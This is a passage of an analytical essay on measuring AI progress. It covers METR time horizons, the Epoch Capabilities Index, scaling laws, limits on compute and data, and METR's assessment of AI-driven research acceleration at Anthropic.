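The people METR times are also new to the task. An employee who knows a company's code might need 20 minutes for something that takes a newcomer two hours. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

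Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The 2025 figures are now out of date, especially for computer use.

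### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

In November 2026 AI companies began to supply data that researchers can use to test how well METR's results generalize. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how agents perform on tasks that the company's employees give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

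Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, since a system may sometimes finish a three-day task and still fail at half of the three-hour ones. But the September announcement on its own could easily suggest that agents did such work reliably.

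In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used the two companies' figures to argue that forecasters had been badly misled. He compared 80% horizons on real work with the horizons expected from METR's graph. Faisal gives Naam's estimates for real work as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The expected horizons for the same models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. For the best models of 1 September, the ratios rise to 177 and 133.

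OpenAI's published success rate provides a check on the low figure for real work. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take around three hours, their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. If their success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's does, their 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes, close to Naam's estimate.

Naam's expected horizons are less secure because METR had not measured them. Naam extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. In November METR found that public models reached about that length with only 50% success. A 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Real-work horizons of nine to 16 minutes are about 10 to 45 times shorter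 than that. At 50% success, the gap between METR's best result and OpenAI's internal work is about twelvefold. Naam is right that the gap is large, but the ratios above 100 come mostly from the extrapolation.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections critics have raised to his argument, one of which is the use of this index. Another is that some tasks at work are impossible, for instance because the data are missing or the idea was wrong. That could matter a great deal at a success rate of 80%. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 80/85, or 94%, of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In the earlier example, where each doubling of length halves the odds, the 80% horizon would drop from four hours to one, with no change in the agent's ability. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, and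 so could employees knowing their own projects when METR's contractors don't.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would matter more than its size. If horizons on real work stayed at a twelfth of METR's, tenfold yearly growth would bring them to METR's current level in about 13 months. But according to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled after June. Four months is a short period, though, and employees were giving agents increasingly complex work. A two-hour task from October may well have been harder than one from June, so the same success rate could hide some progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

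The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and criticises it for making METR remove the most important evidence from a report on its research. Until Anthropic publishes such data, outsiders can't tell whether its agents have the same trouble with everyday work.

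## Do combined test scores show that progress is speeding up?

METR's time horizons come from a few hundred tasks, mostly in software. Measuring whether AI in general is speeding up would take a long record of scores in many subjects, which no single benchmark can supply. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated even faster once models began to make progress on it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This tier can't rank the models of 2023, which would all score close to zero, and it is already too easy to be useful for ranking the next ones.

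### Joining tests into one scale

Educational testers had the same problem with students who sat different exams. Their solution was item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

θ is the ability of the student or model, and b is the difficulty of the question, meaning the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a whole benchmark, P is the expected score. METR's curve uses the same formula, with the logarithm of a model's horizon as θ and the logarithm of a task's length as b.

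Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2:

| Ability (θ) | a(θ − b) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −2 | 12% |
| 140 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | 2 | 88% |
| 160 | 4 | 98% |
| 170 | 6 | 99.8% |

Ability rises by 10 points in every row, but the score rises by 38, 38, 10 and then less than 2 points. Someone who saw only the scores would think that progress had nearly stopped.

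The formula can also put different tests on the same scale. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. The old benchmark's difficulty is then 10 points below this model's ability, and the new one's is 10 points above it. An older model that scores 50% on the old benchmark and a newer model that scores 50% on the new one are therefore 20 points apart in ability, even though they have never taken the same test.

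Real benchmarks differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models become more able. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but models soon score near its maximum.

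The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The results determine only the relative distances between models, so Epoch AI had to choose the numbers on the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

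Combining test scores into a single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. But a single number leaves out some differences between models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Anthropic's models are better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall scores suggest.

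### How fast has the index risen?

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a line to all 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and found a gain of 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

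The index has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. It therefore shows one speed-up, in 2024, and no further one before the summer of 2026.

The growth rate since GPT-5 depends on the end date. By mid-August no newer model had beaten Fable 5, and growth since GPT-5 was about 12 points a year. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record from 163 to 169, as SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports, which brought growth to about 17 points a year. Epoch AI's line, extended forward, doesn't reach 169 until December, so Astra arrived about three months early, but still within the range where Epoch AI expected 90% of new record-holders to fall. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines different tests, Astra only equalled OpenAI's previous model and scored five points below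 Fable 5.1.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had urged caution about an earlier leap by Anthropic's Mythos, because one model is only one data point and a company may have spent unusually heavily on a single training run. Mythos looked far ahead of trend on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale.

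### Was it a jump or a curve?

The most careful test of the 2024 speed-up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, where t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
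|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | a + bt for each kind of model | Constant for reasoning models and for others, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with a change in b | Constant before and after the bend |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
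| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to data up to an early cut-off, used it to predict the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The first cut-off for the ECI was June 2024. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off. It also checked whether dropping data points changed the ranking of the curves, and it prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevented frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

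On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to other models, rather than a single straight line to both. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

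It is easy to see why the data can't decide. Take an imaginary index that gains 6 points a year for two years and then 14 a year for two more, and compare it with the exponential curve 14.25 × 1.4ᵗ − 14.4:

| Year | Line with a bend | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 26 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 68 | 93 |

For the first four years, the exponential and the bent line are never more than about 1.5 points apart. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model is about 3 points either way, so real measurements would hardly be enough to distinguish the two curves. Yet over the next two years the exponential gains 53 points and the bent line only 28. The hyperbola would rise even faster, since it predicts infinite ability on a particular date. A forecast several years ahead therefore depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses, and the data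 don't determine that choice. The straight climb from 2024 to mid-2026 slightly favours the bent line, but Astra's score shows how quickly one model can make that evidence less clear.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which is not how companies have recently been training them. The series also contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real change of pace.

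### Why are there two estimates of the speed-up?

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress sped up from 8 to 15 points a year, compared with 6 to 14 in the newer analysis. For the earlier estimate, it fitted a continuous line with one bend to data from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The newer analysis starts with GPT-4 and uses a separate line for each kind of model.

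The starting date probably explains most of the difference in the early rate. The best score rose from 104 to almost 119 in just over three months around the start of 2022, but only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4's release. Including 2022 makes early progress look faster, although the scores from that time are very uncertain.

The later rates differ partly because a continuous line can't jump. When o1-mini came out, the newer analysis's line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above its line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. A single bent line can only account for that jump with a steeper slope. It may also have to bend early to reach the higher scores in time, so the April date is weak evidence that the speed-up began before the first reasoning models appeared in September.

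The two results are compatible. The earlier analysis gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it, and a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. These ranges are too wide to support an estimate more precise than "about twice as fast".

### Has only checkable work sped up?

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that show a speed-up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

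The correlations between benchmarks partly address this worry. They are nearly as high between fields (0.68) as within one (0.79), so a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at other things too. But a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how fast models are improving in each field. If ten models finished in the same order in mathematics and in history, the correlation would be perfect, even if their mathematics scores had risen faster and faster while their history scores rose at a steady rate.

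WeirdML complicates the objection because it consists of automatically scored programming tasks, yet its scores show no speed-up. A checkable answer is evidently not enough to produce one. Unless this result only reflects a shortage of data, the gains may depend on how closely a test resembles the conditions in which companies train their models.

### Does the scale have equal units?

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, which is that no scale for measuring AI capability has equal units. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but going from 4 to 6 out of 10 in an exam may take far less learning than going from 8 to 10. Speeding up means covering more distance in the same time, so without equal units it is unclear what it means to say that AI progress is speeding up.

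The logistic function sets the size of the ECI's units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other S-shaped functions can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear and that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

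When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so progress that looks linear on the ECI looks exponential when measured by the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. Its horizon was 719 minutes, up from 293 for Opus 4.5. Lewis points out that, in minutes, this one update added more than all previous AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

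Lewis doesn't think the choice of function changes the broad picture much, since replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar chart. The more serious problem is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills reasoning models are best at. Lewis finds that these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, on average. Item response theory can correct for steeper slopes only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. It can't correct for a mix of tests that has shifted towards the new models' strengths.

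METR's data may have the same flaw, because its task set joins a group of very short tasks to a group of longer ones, and the trend bends near the join. If it does, METR's horizons and the ECI are less independent as evidence than they seem. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so Lewis's explanation also predicts no bend there.

Lewis calls this account "far from conclusive", and the complaint about units doesn't affect one part of the speed-up. No ordinary language model matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5 came out more than five months later. That comparison depends only on the models' ranking and release dates. Stretching the scale can't change either, though a different mix of tests might change the ranking. The evidence for the steeper slope is weaker, because it compares progress from about 126 to 138 with progress from about 137 to 162. If points are easier to gain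 at the top of the scale than lower down, some or all of the slope's increase from 6 to 14 could disappear.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones instead of reducing progress to a number. The proofs of 2026 are impressive on any scale, but a list of milestones can't give a growth rate. It can show that AI has improved a lot, but not that progress is speeding up.

### What about speech and vision?

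Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of speech or vision. For speech, the closest thing to a series of scores over time comes from the τ-Voice benchmark. GPT Realtime, released in August 2025, scored 30%, the best system in June 2026 scored 52%, and scores reached 83% late that year. In log-odds, the scale that item response theory uses, this is a gain of 0.9 in ten months and then 1.5 in about five, or roughly three times the pace. But these are only three points from one benchmark, and GPT Realtime may not have been the best system of its time.

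There is less evidence on whether progress in vision is speeding up. The 2026 benchmarks of counting and tracing cover only recent models, and ImageNet had become too easy long before reasoning models existed. One Google model was much better than its predecessor at finding buttons on a screen, but that comparison gives only one rate of progress, and showing a speed-up requires at least two.

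## What drives the gains, and can they continue?

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute, giving it more or better data, using better algorithms, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting it use more compute when it answers. It is hard to credit the 2024 speed-up to any one of these because, as Epoch AI points out, heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at answer time and written reasoning all arrived within a few months. But the inputs have different limits, so how long progress lasts depends on how much each contributes.

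### How fast is each input growing?

Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI (2024) estimate in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* that training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. That rate may be too high for 2026. GPT-4 probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so even fourfold growth would have brought the largest runs past 10²⁷ by early 2026. Yet in December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread adds that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

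Researchers usually express the benefit of better data and algorithms as compute saved. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public data sets and with published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold, or about 1.2-fold a year. The balance may differ in large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text and so gain less from careful filtering. Patel and Han also argue that the main benefit of new designs was to make enormous training runs possible.

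Only scattered figures are available for the other two inputs. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months after the first version of o1, it said it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and answer-time reasoning tenfold, but a single increase is not enough to establish a growth rate.

Answer-time compute is a particular worry because it adds to the cost of every task. If the cost of running an agent doubled faster than its time horizon, the agent would eventually cost more than the person it replaced. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that such growth in answer-time compute is not the main explanation for recent gains.

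### What does more compute buy?

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss, the average error in predicting the next token, depends on a model's size and its training data. They fitted this formula, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what follows "My favourite colour is". The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having a limited number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

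The first row of this table is Chinchilla, a model the team built to test its results. Each later row has ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens as the one above. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute increases 100-fold from one row to the next.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | A/Nᵅ | B/Dᵝ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
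| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6%, and raises the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 14% to 16%. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss by half as much. Small reductions can still matter a great deal in tasks with many steps.

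Gains also depend on how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With the same compute, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, because it trained on more than four times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than this balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run.

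The formula is better at showing diminishing returns than at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted the losses of larger runs poorly, and that its errors grew with the gap in compute. The formula also assumes that methods stay the same, but they have changed.

### How do researchers measure better algorithms?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a common scale of ability and compares their scores with the compute used to train them. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about six each year, with a wide uncertainty range.

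A modest error in the estimated effect of compute causes a large error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that, with unchanged methods, ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score. If a model built a year later scores 8 points higher than its predecessor with the same compute, the new methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(8/10), or about 6.3. But if ten times as much compute adds only 6 points, the same improvement is equivalent to about 22 times as much compute, and if it adds 16 points, only about three times. Many companies also keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to guess one of the main inputs to these estimates.

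Patel and Han's results imply much slower progress. Their two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. But they studied only pretraining, with published methods and runs of at most 10¹⁹ operations, while ability scores also reflect reinforcement learning.

Some algorithms also help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. A test on small models would miss nearly all of this benefit. If compute stopped growing, algorithms might also improve more slowly, because some of the measured progress would depend on bigger runs. Davidson expects this effect to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he thinks they do, because compute doesn't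 grow much between measurements.

McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. If he is right, a shortage of chips or power would slow progress less than the growth in compute before 2024 suggests.

### Why did OpenAI's loss suddenly fall faster?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The losses measure how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in its training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). At these losses, the models typically assigned the correct token probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

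In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

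A scaling law would predict the opposite if compute grew by the same factor every year. The reducible part of the loss would shrink by about the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall would get smaller. If fourfold yearly growth in compute had produced the earlier decline, a decline seven times as fast would need compute to grow by a factor of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart doesn't include training compute, but growth on that scale is not plausible for long.

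Part of the change could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it built GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. But if the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which could hide earlier progress and make the later gains look larger by comparison. Training on more code could also lower the loss on a code sample without improving the model as much elsewhere.

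Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. This fits OpenAI's loss, which barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's experience fits too. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that its later speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's.

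The remaining explanation is that pretraining research has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its models' loss should soon fall more slowly as it runs out of postponed improvements. A lasting acceleration in research would keep the loss falling fast, so results from the 2027 models should help distinguish between the two explanations.

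### Does lower loss mean a more capable model?

Only partly. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
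| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

This may be why the capability indices show no bend in early 2026 to match OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their ability came from this skill rather than pretraining. If so, better pretraining in 2026 could have replaced gains that previously came from longer reasoning. METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

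In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives a rough estimate of how much progress comes from lower pretraining loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%), so roughly half the progress came from something other than lower loss. Leading companies' private models may differ.

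### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly at first because it started as a small share of training compute. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in one year, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. The following year it can grow at most eightfold, even if it takes all training compute, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total.

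*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues on these grounds that the recent acceleration could be temporary. Reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the boost ended soon, it would have brought the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year in total.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. By November, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 27 hours. It would have been about 16 hours if time horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months after GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising at least as fast as before.

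This doesn't show that reinforcement learning can keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in 2026, so it may have become the main source of gains as reinforcement learning's contribution weakened. A company that trains its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still increase its total training compute, even if reinforcement learning already uses half of it.

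The blogger nostalgebraist reads the data differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and both companies then continued at the faster rate. On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning sped up progress once at each company, and Anthropic's later speed-up need not be evidence of a second acceleration across the industry.

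### Electricity, chips, money and text

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecast one-gigawatt data centre campuses for single AI companies by 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of 800,000 American homes. If such a campus held 500,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could do 10²⁶ operations in just over two days. Power therefore leaves room for much larger training runs than those behind most Claude models of 2026, although the same chips may also have to serve users and run experiments. Continued exponential growth would use up that room. Four more years of fourfold growth a year would multiply compute by 256, and more efficient chips would offset only part of the extra demand for power.

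Local opposition could make new data-centre sites harder to find. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that on 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Companies can build elsewhere, but moving a project takes time.

Chips are already a tighter limit in China. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). American companies can buy the best chips, but growing compute 4.5-fold a year would require them to spend about 3.2 times as much each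 year. This assumes that chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reported in 2023.

Few companies can keep tripling their spending for long. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues judged that companies had enough cash to increase spending 100- to 1,000-fold. If spending tripled every year from 2023, it would reach that limit between 2027 and 2030. Companies are already borrowing heavily. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If profits disappoint, lenders could force a slowdown well before chips or electricity run out.

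Human-written text looks like the scarcest input. The last row of the scaling-law table requires 140 trillion tokens, about 14 times the estimated stock of high-quality text on the public internet. Developers can use lower-quality text or have models generate more, and reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers rather than more web pages. Patel and Han note that training on the same text dozens of times works less well than training on a larger, less selective collection. They did not test model-written text. They say pretraining's main source of progress will stall if such text proves a poor substitute, but they have no particular reason to expect that.

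Companies can also slow down by choice. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

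## Is AI speeding up AI research?

The concern behind Anthropic's six-week delay is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If this has begun, AI will improve faster from now on than trends from earlier years suggest.

Progress can slow down even in a loop like this, because research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose one step of progress takes a research team a year, and each step makes the team 1.5 times as fast. If every step takes the same amount of work, the next two take eight months and just over five. If each step instead takes twice as much work as the one before, the next two take 16 and 21 months. Without the speed-up, they would take two and four years. It is therefore easier to show that AI speeds up research today than to show that progress will keep accelerating.

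### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not ask to try unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

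Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimate varies a good deal with how one analyses it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
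| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence it saw | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

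Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models don't fit the view that its progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Data on public models alone could support that view. Data on the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

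METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure.

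The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

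Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

There are still reasons to give that judgement some weight. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and Mowshowitz notes that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for continued access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could put that at risk. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety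 and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

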